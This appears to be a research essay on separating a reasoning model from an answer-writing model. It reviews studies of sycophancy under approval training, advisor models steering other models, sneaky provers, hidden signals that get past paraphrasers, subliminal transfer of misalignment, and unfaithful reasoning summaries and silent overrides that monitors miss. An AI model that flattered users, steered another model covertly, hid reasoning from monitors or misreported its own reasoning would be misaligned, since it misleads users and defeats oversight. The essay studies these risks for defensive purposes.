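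OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader used in training also scored the tests. If it did, some of the apparent improvement may come from the model switching to flattery that the grader can't recognise, much as the booking model found a way round its veto. Conlon and Schwardmann's flat trend is another reason not to assume the problem is nearly solved. It doesn't refute the gains at OpenAI, though, because they used different prompts and looked across many companies.

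The theory also points to the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when training on approval makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Let p be the probability that the model agrees before training and q the probability afterwards. Let r be the reward and β the strength of the training. M₁ is the average of e^(βr) over answers that agree with the user, and M₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, then

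q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] · (M₁ / M₀).

Training thus multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀. If that ratio is 20, a model that agreed 1% of the time before training agrees about 17% of the time afterwards. If the rewards favour correction, the ratio is below 1 and the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

To see which case is more common, the researchers wrote prompts containing a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the best-scoring answer from larger and larger samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts, but on the remaining majority, selecting for approval in this way made it less common.

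The formula also gives a correction. Whenever M₁ is larger than M₀, the developer subtracts

λ = (1/β) · log(M₁/M₀)

from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief. This lowers M₁ until it equals M₀, so the odds of agreement stay where they were before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* includes a proof that no other way of preventing the increase changes the trained model less, but no experiment with the correction itself. It also requires a reliable way to tell when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong.

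This evidence weakens the case for blaming the split if a face becomes sycophantic. GPT-4o flattered people without having a separate face, and its successor flattered them less after OpenAI changed the reward. The strict design doesn't require approval to be the face's only reward. A developer could also reward the face for admitting failures and penalise it for agreeing with mistakes, while still keeping those scores away from the mind.

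Honesty is harder to reward when nobody knows the right answer in advance. OpenAI could reward honesty about a missing image because it had removed the image, but no one can check whether the restaurant will succeed on the day someone asks. The developer could use the mind's forecast in place of the truth, and penalise the face for agreeing with a hopeful investor when the forecast was unfavourable. That would train the face to report the mind's forecast faithfully, but the forecast itself could still be mistaken or dishonest.

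## Reasoners trained to influence another model

A face that reports the mind's forecast faithfully will still mislead people if the mind has learned to choose what it writes for the effect it will have. Demski argued that a mind rewarded through a face's answers would learn to serve that face. The two-model spillover runs gave this some support, since a penalty on the face's output made some minds leave words out. Neither the argument nor the runs show how well one model can learn to get a chosen result out of another. Researchers working on a different problem have tested that, because they wanted one model to influence another.

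### Advisor models

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adapt models that only their owners can retrain, such as GPT-5 and Claude. A small open model, the advisor, writes advice for each request. A larger model, the student, reads the request and the advice and writes the answer. Reinforcement learning uses a score for each answer to make the advisor more likely to write the kind of advice that preceded good answers. The student's weights never change. In the split between mind and face, the advisor is the mind and the student is the face, so the reward for the face's answers trains only the mind.

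Three of the tasks rewarded nothing but taste. In one, five named users wanted reviews of books and films, each at a different length between 10 and 1,000 words, and the prompt didn't mention who wanted what. With L as the length of the review and P as the length the user preferred, the reward was

1 / (1 + |L − P| / P).

In the first task, users wanted reviews of different lengths, and a 500-word review for someone who wanted 10 words would earn a reward of 0.02. The advisor saw only the user's name and the request, but after training the reviews earned 0.94 on average. In the second task, users differed in reading level, and 99.6% of the reviews matched the user's level. In the third, students had different preferences for how worked mathematics solutions were presented, and the reward reached 0.948. The trained advisor did better than writing every user's preferences into the student model's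 prompt.

The advisor's instructions told it to think about length, but it could learn without this hint. When Asawa and colleagues removed the hint, the advisor reached the same score after 20 passes through the data instead of 5. This matters because nobody would tell a mind to look for whatever flatters a user.

These results meet both conditions for steering. The advisor's text changed with what the scorer rewarded, and the change affected the final answer. The rewarded preferences were harmless, though, and a formula or another language model did the scoring. No published experiment seems to have trained a strong reasoner on real users' ratings of a separate face model.

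The other tasks had right answers or measurable results. The table compares how each model performed alone and with a trained advisor's text. The advisors received no further training for their new recipients.

| Task | Student used in training | Other recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8% to 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% to 85.6% |
| Translating Kalamang, a language with few speakers, similarity to a reference | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 to 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 to 47.8; Claude Haiku 4.5: 40.2 to 45.1 |
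| Fixing software, average steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 to 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 to 26.3; GPT-5: 8.1 to 7.1 |
| Review length, reward | GPT-4o mini: 0.94 after training | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.433 to 0.836 |

The tax test had only 25 problems, so its percentages are rough. Advice from an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on those problems to 52%.

On the translation task, Asawa and colleagues also compared training a small Qwen model directly with training only its advisor. Direct training raised the Qwen model's score from 31.2 to 42.4. Training the advisor instead raised it to 39.0, about 70% of that gain. Freezing the face therefore gives limited protection if the reward can still influence the mind's training.

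The advice stayed readable in the examples that Asawa and colleagues printed. One user, Matei, wanted 10-word reviews. Before training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words on *Frankenstein*, covering its themes and historical context. After training, its advice specified about 8 to 10 words and included a sample sentence. In the software task, the advice changed from a long general plan to a single search command. But these are a handful of examples, and the researchers didn't measure readability across the whole set.

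The advisor's sample sentence praised the book, so the advisor had more or less written the review, including the verdict, and the student could simply copy it. If a mind learned to do this for its face, approval would again train the model that writes the answer, even though the two models were nominally separate.

An advisor is only roughly comparable to a mind, because it was usually the weaker of the two models, the student did most of the reasoning, and the student's prompt instructed it to follow the advice. Advice made no significant difference when GPT-4o mini could already solve the problems, as on a standard mathematics test. A mind would pass much more information to its face, which gives it more room for influence.

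Later work has made advisors better at this. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a separate model review failed attempts and suggest better advice, then used a selection of those suggestions to train the advisor. On a test of tool use, with Gemini and Claude models receiving the advice, their eight-billion-weight advisors beat advisors trained on reward alone by 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points. The advice also transferred between the two model families.

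### A toy example

A mind can start steering the face without a plan and with little incentive. Suppose it can give the face either a neutral or a flattering brief about the friend's restaurant, and at first chooses each half of the time. The face follows whichever brief it gets. Answers get an average approval of 0.6 with the neutral brief and 0.8 with the flattering one. The forecast is correct 90% of the time with either, because the brief affects only the tone.

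Let p be the probability of the flattering brief, and let θ be the log-odds, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient rule from the spillover experiments then gives an expected push on θ of

p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀),

where R₁ is the average reward after a flattering brief and R₀ the average after a neutral one. If the reward is approval, this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.05. If the reward is correctness, it comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.

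If each training step adds the expected push to θ, the mind will choose the flattering brief 90% of the time after about 66 steps. If approval makes up a share w of the reward and correctness makes up the rest, the push falls to 0.05w, so the mind takes longer to reach the same result. With w at 0.08, reaching 90% would take about 830 steps.

Rewarding correctness discourages flattery if flattery makes the answer worse. But if the flattering brief lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.85, flattery still earns more reward whenever approval has more than a fifth of the weight. Often flattery won't lower accuracy at all. After Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor on students' tastes in mathematics solutions, the advisor and student together solved about as many problems on the standard test as the student did alone. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that the advice had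 changed.

The mind can also drift from neutral when the push is zero. Agrawal and colleagues analyse a similar model with two pieces of advice and the same p(1 − p) factor. In some situations, both pieces of advice lead to the same behaviour, but corrections learned there can still shift the parameter that governs advice everywhere else, for better or worse. Other parts of training could likewise teach a mind that never receives approval to write flattering briefs, though approval wouldn't strengthen the habit.

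### A task score before the face writes

The toy example has separate numbers for approval and correctness, but a real user gives a single rating. Three stars out of five might mean that the restaurant forecast was shallow or that the answer was cold. If a rating is the average of substance and style, an answer that deserves 0.9 for substance and 0.5 for style gets 0.7. An answer that deserves 0.6 for substance and 0.8 for style also gets 0.7, so nobody can recover the two scores from the rating alone.

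A developer could ask people to rate substance and style separately. This helps only if they can judge the substance without being swayed by the style, which Wen and colleagues' raters often couldn't do.

It also matters that the reward comes after the student answers. In the tax task, the reward was 1 for the right figure and 0 for any other, regardless of style. Because the student produced the figure, the advisor learned whatever wording led the student to the right one. A mind rewarded this way would learn to write whatever makes its face state the right answer. That is far less worrying than learning to flatter, but the mind's text would still serve to manage the face as well as to record the reasoning.

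To avoid this, the developer needs to score the mind's conclusion before the face writes anything. For code, that means running the mind's program, and for arithmetic, checking its answer against a known one. Nobody can score the mind's conclusion about the restaurant on the day, but old cases might serve instead. The developer could give the mind the figures for restaurants that opened five years ago, score its forecasts against what happened, and hope that the habits carry over to new questions. The developer would have to make sure that the mind's training data didn't include how those restaurants fared.

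### Provers that help and provers that mislead

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used school mathematics problems, which have known answers, to study what a strong model learns when a weaker one judges its work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a small model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution was correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation.

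The prover had two roles, specified in its prompt. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, which made it harder to fool, and then trained the prover again. They also had human contractors judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each.

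The helpful solutions became easier for people to check over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as they had judged the untrained model's solutions, although the model now solved many more problems. People caught fewer of the sneaky solutions in later rounds. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might hide a single wrong step in otherwise sound work. The figures on how often people caught sneaky solutions come from a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed.

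So a model can learn from a small verifier how to inform people or how to mislead them, depending on the reward. A mind that learns to persuade its face might likewise be able to persuade the people and monitors who read its text. However, the verifier only gave scores, so the game doesn't show that a prover can control what another model writes.

A third reward, the closest to plain approval, depended only on convincing the verifier, and the prover was assigned no role. The prover eventually learned to convince the verifier with wrong answers, and the researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those failures generally delayed the drop in accuracy, but a second flawed pilot found no clear change in how well people could judge the solutions.

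As one baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correctness alone, as the strict split would train a mind. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately. Nothing suggests that the prover was hiding anything, but the result is still a difficulty for the strict split, because a developer can't compare the face's answer with the mind's reasoning without being able to read that reasoning.

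In July 2024, some months before Kokotajlo and Demski's exchange, Kirchner and colleagues suggested a remedy much like a face model. One model would reason purely for accuracy, and a second would translate its reasoning into a proof that people can follow. They preferred this to training the reasoning to be legible, which might limit the model's performance and encourage it to hide its intentions.

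In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver on whether its answers were correct, then froze it and trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer. Because the solver was rewarded for its own answer before any translator existed, its training did not reward steering the translator.

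The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on 1,024 test problems. The solver got 57.0% of them right and the translator 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. A single model trained with roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method got 22.3% right. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of using two models, since Kim and Lee say that the single model's lack of a separate chain of thought could be another main cause of its low score. They also ran no tests with people, so they haven't shown that the translation makes answers easier to check.

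The translator must keep the solver's answer, so when that answer is wrong, it can convince the verifier only by making a mistake look right. Kim and Lee also use the known answers in the reward, penalising the translator when a wrong solution is more convincing than average. A face model for restaurant advice could not be checked this way, because there would be no known correct answers.

Another recent method rewards a model for how its reasoning affects a second model, but aims for accuracy. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a chain of thought if another model can use it to predict how the first would answer altered versions of a question. Flattering the second model wouldn't help it make those predictions. But the method grades the reasoning, so a developer who used it would have to give up the rule against doing so.

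### Open steering and hidden signals

The advisor steered openly when it specified a review of 8 to 10 words, since anyone who read the advice could see the instruction. A mind that wrote "lead with the friend's experience, the user is excited" would also be steering openly, and a monitor could flag the sentence.

Open steering becomes harder to recognise when the mind only selects and arranges true facts. Someone who reads one set of pages can see every sentence but can't tell whether the mind chose the emphasis to fit the restaurant or the user. A developer could find out by giving the mind the same restaurant with several users and comparing the pages. If the pages differ, the developer could give the face the pages written for another user and see whether its answer changes.

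Agrawal and colleagues' selection method suggests an easier first check. Their advisor calculates how likely the student's recorded response is with and without the advice. A large difference suggests that the advice influenced the response. The method uses this difference to select which suggestions to learn from, but a developer could use a similar calculation to find the passages in the mind's text that most influence the face's output. The results would be rough because the calculation relies on the advisor's predictions rather than the student's actual probabilities.

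A hidden signal is a choice of words or layout that affects the face in a way a human reader wouldn't notice. Advice that relies on quirks specific to GPT-4o mini should do little for a model from another company. The review-length advisor nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's reward, so much of its influence must have come through ordinary language. Claude's reward of 0.836 was still below GPT-4o mini's 0.94, and Asawa and colleagues attribute such gaps to advice tailored to the original student. Tailored advice needn't contain a hidden signal. For example, training might lead the advisor to specify slightly fewer words than the user wants because GPT-4o mini tends to run over. The transfer scores can't distinguish this kind of tailoring from a hidden signal.

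There is also some evidence that models don't hide a code in the reasoning they write for themselves. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* reports training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work from paraphrased versions of its own reasoning. If the model had been storing useful information in the exact wording, its performance should have gotten worse, but it didn't. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an early reasoning model, and it had no separate face to influence.

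### How much gets through a paraphraser

A paraphraser between the mind and the face limits how much information hidden signals can carry. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained language models to use encoded reasoning and tested how much of it survived paraphrasing. Under the right conditions, even the best encoding schemes they built could carry no more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text, or the answers to three yes-or-no questions in about 170 words of English.

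If that limit holds, 10 kilobytes of the mind's reasoning can carry at most 30 hidden bits to the face. That is very little for a secret plan in which each step builds on the one before, but the choice in the toy example takes only one bit. A paraphraser may therefore stop a mind from passing such a plan to the face without stopping it from passing on which users like to be flattered.

The figure also covers only particular schemes and a particular defence from 2023, and a more capable mind might get more through. *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, the post that announced the paper, suggests using trusted, less capable models as paraphrasers. Such a paraphraser is less likely to cooperate with the mind, but a weak one may damage difficult reasoning.

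The channel from the mind to the face can be narrower if the mind doesn't have to send prose. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation (2026)* describes an advisor that can only fill in a fixed form using a list of approved directives, with 6 entries for a shopping task and 103 for a financial one. Choosing one of 103 entries conveys less than 7 bits, and the developer can read the whole list in advance. A mind could send a forecast and a confidence level this way, but the face would have to make up the explanation.

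Using thirty bits of capacity to communicate also requires a shared code, so that the face reacts to each bit in the intended way, and a paraphraser's leaks don't supply one. Training could. If both models are trained on one score, they can develop a code together, because any accidental signal that raises the score will become more common in the mind's output and have more effect on the face. If the face is frozen, the mind can still learn by trial and error which phrasings the face responds to, much as the advisors learned what worked on their students. If only the face is trained on approval, it may come to read things into the mind's habits of expression, but the mind isn't rewarded for changing those habits. Not training the mind on approval therefore does more to prevent a learned code than paraphrasing its output does.

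### Different starting weights

Two copies of the same model may not need to learn a code from scratch. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. The researchers told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a student model on the lists. The student came to prefer owls too. A later version of the work, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), reports that the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%.

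Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in the same way, through chains of thought as well as numbers. The researchers had a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code write out reasoning for school mathematics problems. They then removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. A student trained on what remained gave misaligned answers to unrelated, neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

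The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. It also required training, since a model's preferences didn't change when Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's numbers in its prompt. A face that only reads the mind's text therefore isn't at risk from this effect. A face trained to imitate that text could be, and so could a mind trained on text from an approval-trained face.

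Subliminal learning also weakens one of Demski's suggestions, which was to filter a deceptive pair's outputs for honesty and train a new system, starting from the same base model, on those that pass. If subliminal learning applies here, the new system could pick up some of the first pair's bad habits even from entirely honest examples. A better filter wouldn't prevent this, but starting from a different base model might.

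How far it applies is in dispute. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments with open models, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one set of runs, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none, not far above the original 8.9%.

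This is a good reason to doubt that traits spread easily between models in general. It's less reassuring for a face, which might well run under the same system prompt in training and in use. Nief and colleagues also couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. Cloud and colleagues also prove, without relying on LoRA, that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces can't move the student away from the teacher and will almost always move it closer. The proof doesn't establish how much closer, so the effect could be too small to matter.

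While this remains unsettled, giving the mind and face different starting weights is a precaution that has little downside, though the face might misread the mind a little more often than a copy would. It doesn't prevent open steering, since an advisor that had trained only with GPT-4o mini could still send Claude instructions on how long Matei's review should be.

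## Summaries that differ from the reasoning behind them

Even if a mind doesn't try to steer anyone, the model that turns its pages into readable text may misreport them. OpenAI and Anthropic already use a step like this. They hide their reasoning models' chains of thought and offer customers a summary written by a second model.

### Who can read the reasoning

OpenAI doesn't give outside developers the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. They can request a summary, though some may first have to verify their organisation, according to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only a summary. Anyone can see the raw reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss by running it on their own computer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks people who host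 the model to return the full chain of thought unless a request excludes it.

Anthropic now shows less of its models' reasoning than it used to. According to an older help page, *extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning when the Claude 4 models had switched to summaries. Under the current rules in *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, and the newest models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic says summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while preventing misuse.

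| Text | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The reasoning model | The company, or anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| Summary | A second model | Developers who request it, and their users if the product displays it |
| Answer | The reasoning model | The user |

Unlike a face, a summariser doesn't write the answer, so a developer can train it to be brief and accurate without asking whether anybody likes the result. If a summariser dropped the forecast that the friend's restaurant will close, the user could still find it in the answer, but would never learn of it if a face dropped it. Errors in today's summaries therefore show how hard it is for one model to condense another's reasoning, but they are only indirect evidence about what approval training would do to a face.

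Anthropic also says the reasoning model never receives the summary, so it can't adjust its reasoning during a conversation to suit the summariser. Training on users' ratings could still connect the model's reasoning to the summariser, as Baker and colleagues warned.

Outside researchers, like users, cannot check OpenAI's summaries against the reasoning behind them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and scored only their written assessments. The researchers left the summaries out because many were empty and the rest were, at best, compressed and possibly unfaithful accounts of the reasoning.

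### Summaries checked against the full text

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues compared summaries with the hidden reasoning. On a set of programming problems, Claude's reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. A summary has to leave things out, so the difference in length alone is not a sign of dishonesty. The important question is whether the summary would mislead a reader about the reasoning.

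The researchers used problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students. They obtained 18 apparently complete traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, each for a different problem. After AI tools flagged possible discrepancies, the researchers read every pair of texts themselves.

In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The problems had been public for more than a year, and one trace refers to a "known answer", so Opus had probably memorised at least some of the answers. In 8 of the 9 cases, the summary also gave the answer early, accurately reflecting the order of the reasoning.

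In the ninth case, the summary differs only slightly from the reasoning. Both open with the answer, 293, and go through the same calculation, but the reasoning introduces it with "Let me verify by computing" and the summary with "Let me set up coordinates". Someone who read only the summary could easily think the answer came from the calculation, when the model was checking a number it already had.

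Panfilov and colleagues describe two other errors. In one, Opus half-remembered a value for the area of a triangle, put a question mark after it, abandoned it, and worked out the correct area, 507√3. The summary presents the abandoned value as fact and gives the correct one a little later, without mentioning that they conflict. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find a probability about twelve letters grouped at random into pairs. It counted 1,920 favourable groupings out of 10,395 and simplified the fraction to 128/693. The summary leaves out all of this mathematics and covers only the end of the reasoning, where the model considered how to present its answer.

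These look like the mistakes of a weaker model, and Panfilov and colleagues read them that way too. If the summariser were distorting the reasoning to make it look better, it would be unlikely to leave two different areas in the same paragraph. Still, two of the three errors make the reasoning look more rigorous than it was, by presenting a guess as a fact and a check as a derivation. Approval training would encourage both. The third makes a competent solution look empty, and it's hard to see why anyone would reward that. Three errors are too few to settle the matter. A summariser that is merely weak should err in both directions, so a company that holds both the reasoning and the summaries could count, over thousands of summaries, whether errors make the reasoning look better more often than worse.

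Panfilov and colleagues also mention a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries among the other traces they read, but they give no rate, and the pairs they checked systematically are milder than that phrase suggests. They also worry about legibility. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning about the letters is full of clipped fragments such as "Need step by step", while the summary is in smooth, chatty English, so a user couldn't tell from it how hard the original was to follow. This can happen even when the summary contains no false statements, because the summariser is meant to tidy the text.

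A perfect summary would also reproduce any gaps in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects cases in which the written steps leave out what produced the answer. In one, a model worked backwards from a hint and invented an intermediate value to fit.

Models also have trouble reporting on their own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted hints into the chains of thought of three reasoning models. The hints reliably changed the answers. When asked to explain the change, the models failed to mention the most extreme hints more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated explanations that sounded respectable.

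Such an explanation is false, but it is deceptive only if the model could still see the inserted text when it gave the explanation. OpenAI's guide describes a multi-step conversation in which the system discards the reasoning after each step and keeps only the inputs and outputs. The model would then have to guess why it had given its earlier answer, and a plausible guess can look the same as a deliberate attempt to hide the reason.

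### Where a false summary of a document begins

Summaries of hidden reasoning are hard to study because few people can see the reasoning itself. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues at the University of Illinois avoided this problem by having models summarise ordinary documents. They asked what happens when a model disagrees with the text it has to summarise, and whether its reasoning reveals any change it makes.

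The test used 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words and written like reports on large scientific studies. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim. One might conclude that babies should sleep on their backs, which the models treat as true, and the other that babies should sleep on their stomachs, which they treat as false. The model had to summarise each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the document's claim unchanged, and the model could add a separate note saying that the claim was wrong. The worst failure was a summary that gave the opposite claim with no sign of the change. Its reader might get better advice about babies but would be misled about what the study had found.

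Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 versions of models from eight families and looked closely at the reasoning of three: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Without reasoning first, these three summarised faithfully about 99% of the time when they agreed with the claim. When they disagreed, the rate was 67% for Claude, 79% for GPT-4o and 83% for DeepSeek. They could clearly do the task, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference.

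The researchers then asked the models to write out their reasoning before each summary. They ran all 940 documents with disagreeable claims through the three models twice, with and without a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, which should have produced 5,640 chains of thought. The published totals add up to 5,425 because the researchers could not extract any reasoning from the other 215 responses, nearly all of them Claude's. Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, sorted the chains into seven categories. The table gives the percentages for the runs with the standing instruction.

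| Category | What happens | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful reasoning and output | The reasoning is neutral and the summary reports the claim | 17.6 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Transparent override | The reasoning calls the claim false and announces a correction | 11.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| Silent override | The reasoning discusses structure or style, and the summary changes the claim anyway | 3.2 | 13.4 | 7.8 |
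| Rationalised override | The reasoning argues that the document is untrustworthy, which justifies not reporting it | 65.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Reframing cascade | The reasoning decides that the document is fiction or a thought experiment | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Capability override | The model solves the problem itself and reports its own answer | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Compliant reasoning, defecting output | The reasoning commits to reporting the claim, and the summary doesn't | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

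Without the instruction, the figures for Claude and GPT-4o barely moved. DeepSeek's rationalised overrides rose to 14.6% and its reframings to 7.2%.

The last category would be the clearest evidence of deception at the final step, since the model writes that it will be faithful and then does the opposite. It is almost empty, as the percentages work out to about six chains, one from Claude and five from DeepSeek. Zahraei and colleagues call this "conditionally reassuring", because a model that reasons its way to a faithful summary nearly always seems to write one.

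Silent overrides are less reassuring. In these cases too, the false statement first appears in the summary, with no warning sign in the reasoning, but the model never promised anything. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss all of these cases, which make up about half of GPT-4o's failures and roughly two-fifths of DeepSeek's.

Claude's failures mostly begin in its reasoning, before it writes the summary. In almost two-thirds of its chains, the reasoning turns from reporting the document to whether anyone should believe it. Reasoning also made Claude much worse at the task, with only 10% of its summaries faithful when it disagreed with the document's claim. When it agreed, 42% were faithful, partly because it started treating true but surprising claims as parody or hypothetical. This is another reason to be careful about giving a face its own chain of thought, since a face that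 judges the mind's conclusion may withhold it.

### Limits of the labels

The judge's instructions make the near-empty category hard to interpret. Zahraei and colleagues gave Qwen, the judge, both the reasoning and the summary but told it to base its label only on the reasoning. A judge must also consider the summary to identify a defecting output, or to distinguish a silent override from a neutral chain of reasoning with a faithful summary.

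The published figures suggest that this caused errors. When DeepSeek had the standing instruction, a separate run of the same judge labelled about 673 of its 940 summaries faithful, but the run that labelled the chains put about 764 of them in the category for faithful reasoning and output. At least 91 of those chains therefore led to summaries that the other run judged unfaithful. Repeating the subtraction for DeepSeek without the instruction, and for Claude with and without it, brings the total to at least 290. If the reasoning in those cases was neutral, failures at the last step are far more common than the six defecting outputs suggest.

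Many of the 290 may be trivial, though. The rules for labelling summaries count phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging, and therefore as unfaithful, because they put distance between the writer and the claim, but most people would call such phrasing careful reporting. Without rereading the summaries, one can't tell how many inverted a claim and how many only attributed it to a source.

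Five people checked a sample of 100 of the judge's labels for summaries, and their majority view on faithfulness matched the judge's every time. This supports the summary labels, at least as the rules define them. The study reports no such check for the reasoning categories, which require a subtler judgment about the purpose of a chain of thought.

The kind of reasoning also differs, because the models wrote it under a heading in their visible reply, as the prompt asked. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether ungraded reasoning would be more candid, which Kokotajlo's proposal depends on. But they do show that a model can write harmless-looking notes about a document and then misreport the document.

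The misreporting may be less severe with real text than with the invented documents. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, the models were still unfaithful to a good share of them, but only 2 of 4,592 responses silently inverted the claim. In most of the unfaithful responses, the model hedged the claim. None of the reasoning was classified as defecting. The researchers think the models soften these claims rather than reverse them because informal posts assert them less forcefully.

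### Error, habit and deception

Since the models could do the task, the main alternative to deception is a habit learned in training. Zahraei and colleagues examined this in open models whose developers had released versions from several training stages. One was Tulu-3 70B, which first learned to imitate good answers and then went through direct preference optimisation, a form of approval training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On documents about dangerous or prejudiced claims, silent inversions rose from 6% of summaries before this second stage to 47% after it. Hedging, which a reader can at least notice, rose only from 2% to 5%.

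Training on preferences made the model less faithful and its failures harder to see. This is fairly direct evidence for the concern about a face model, because Tulu was given the true content and learned to replace it. It doesn't show that the model intended to mislead anyone. The researchers suggest that the training pairs had penalised faithful summaries of harmful claims, and a model could learn to avoid such summaries without any view about what the reader would believe.

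Tulu's reward model also preferred faithful summaries overall, though much less reliably on dangerous or prejudiced claims, so it was not simply rewarding falsehood. A separate training run used rebuilt preference pairs that favoured the faithful summary of a disagreeable document. The gap in faithfulness between agreeable and disagreeable documents fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points. As with sycophancy, changing what the approval reward favours helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem.

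Telling the models to be faithful worked less well. An instruction to report only what the document stated usually helped, but it made five of the fifteen models compared less faithful. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B often reported an offensive claim accurately and added a note of disagreement. The instruction ruled out such notes, and the model's faithfulness on documents about social groups fell by 26 points. A face model told to add nothing to the mind's conclusion might likewise change the conclusion when it can't comment on it.

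The categories should be judged differently on intent. A capability override, such as replacing a wrong integral with the right one, is a helpful correction made in the wrong place. A rationalised override is deliberate, since the model argues for it in its reasoning, but the model may sincerely see it as refusing to spread misinformation. It becomes deceptive when the summary hides the decision from the reader. A silent override has no stated motive to judge. Only a defecting output comes with evidence that the model had meant to do something else, and even that could be a lapse.

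A face would do much the same job as these models, but it would summarize the mind's reasoning instead of a document. The risk of an unfaithful summary should be greatest when the mind reaches a conclusion that the face has learned to avoid. On contested political, moral and scientific questions, where the models had no firm belief, their summaries were about equally faithful whichever side a document took. A face would probably have no firm belief about a friend's restaurant either, so if it softened the mind's forecast, it would more likely be seeking good ratings than disagreeing with the mind.

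In o1's invented references and most of Claude's overrides, the plan was already in the reasoning. In the silent overrides and the faulty reasoning summaries, the last stage of writing introduced the error, and the earlier text was sound or at least contained no sign of it. In those cases, a developer who discarded or retrained the mind would be fixing the wrong component.

Users of a commercial reasoning model can't check a summary of its reasoning against the original, as they could with a summary of a document, because only the company has the original.

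## Checking the face against the reasoning: GPT-6 Astra and two remedies

The best reply to the worry about relocation is that the company can compare the face's output with the mind's reasoning. If the face lies while the mind's reasoning is honest, a monitor that reads both should detect the mismatch. This requires that access to the reasoning make monitors much better, and that the reasoning stay revealing as models improve. In December 2025, OpenAI published good evidence that reading the reasoning helps. Nine months later, its new flagship model gave reason to doubt that the reasoning will stay revealing.

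### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

In their December paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to monitor a range of reasoning models. They gave the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

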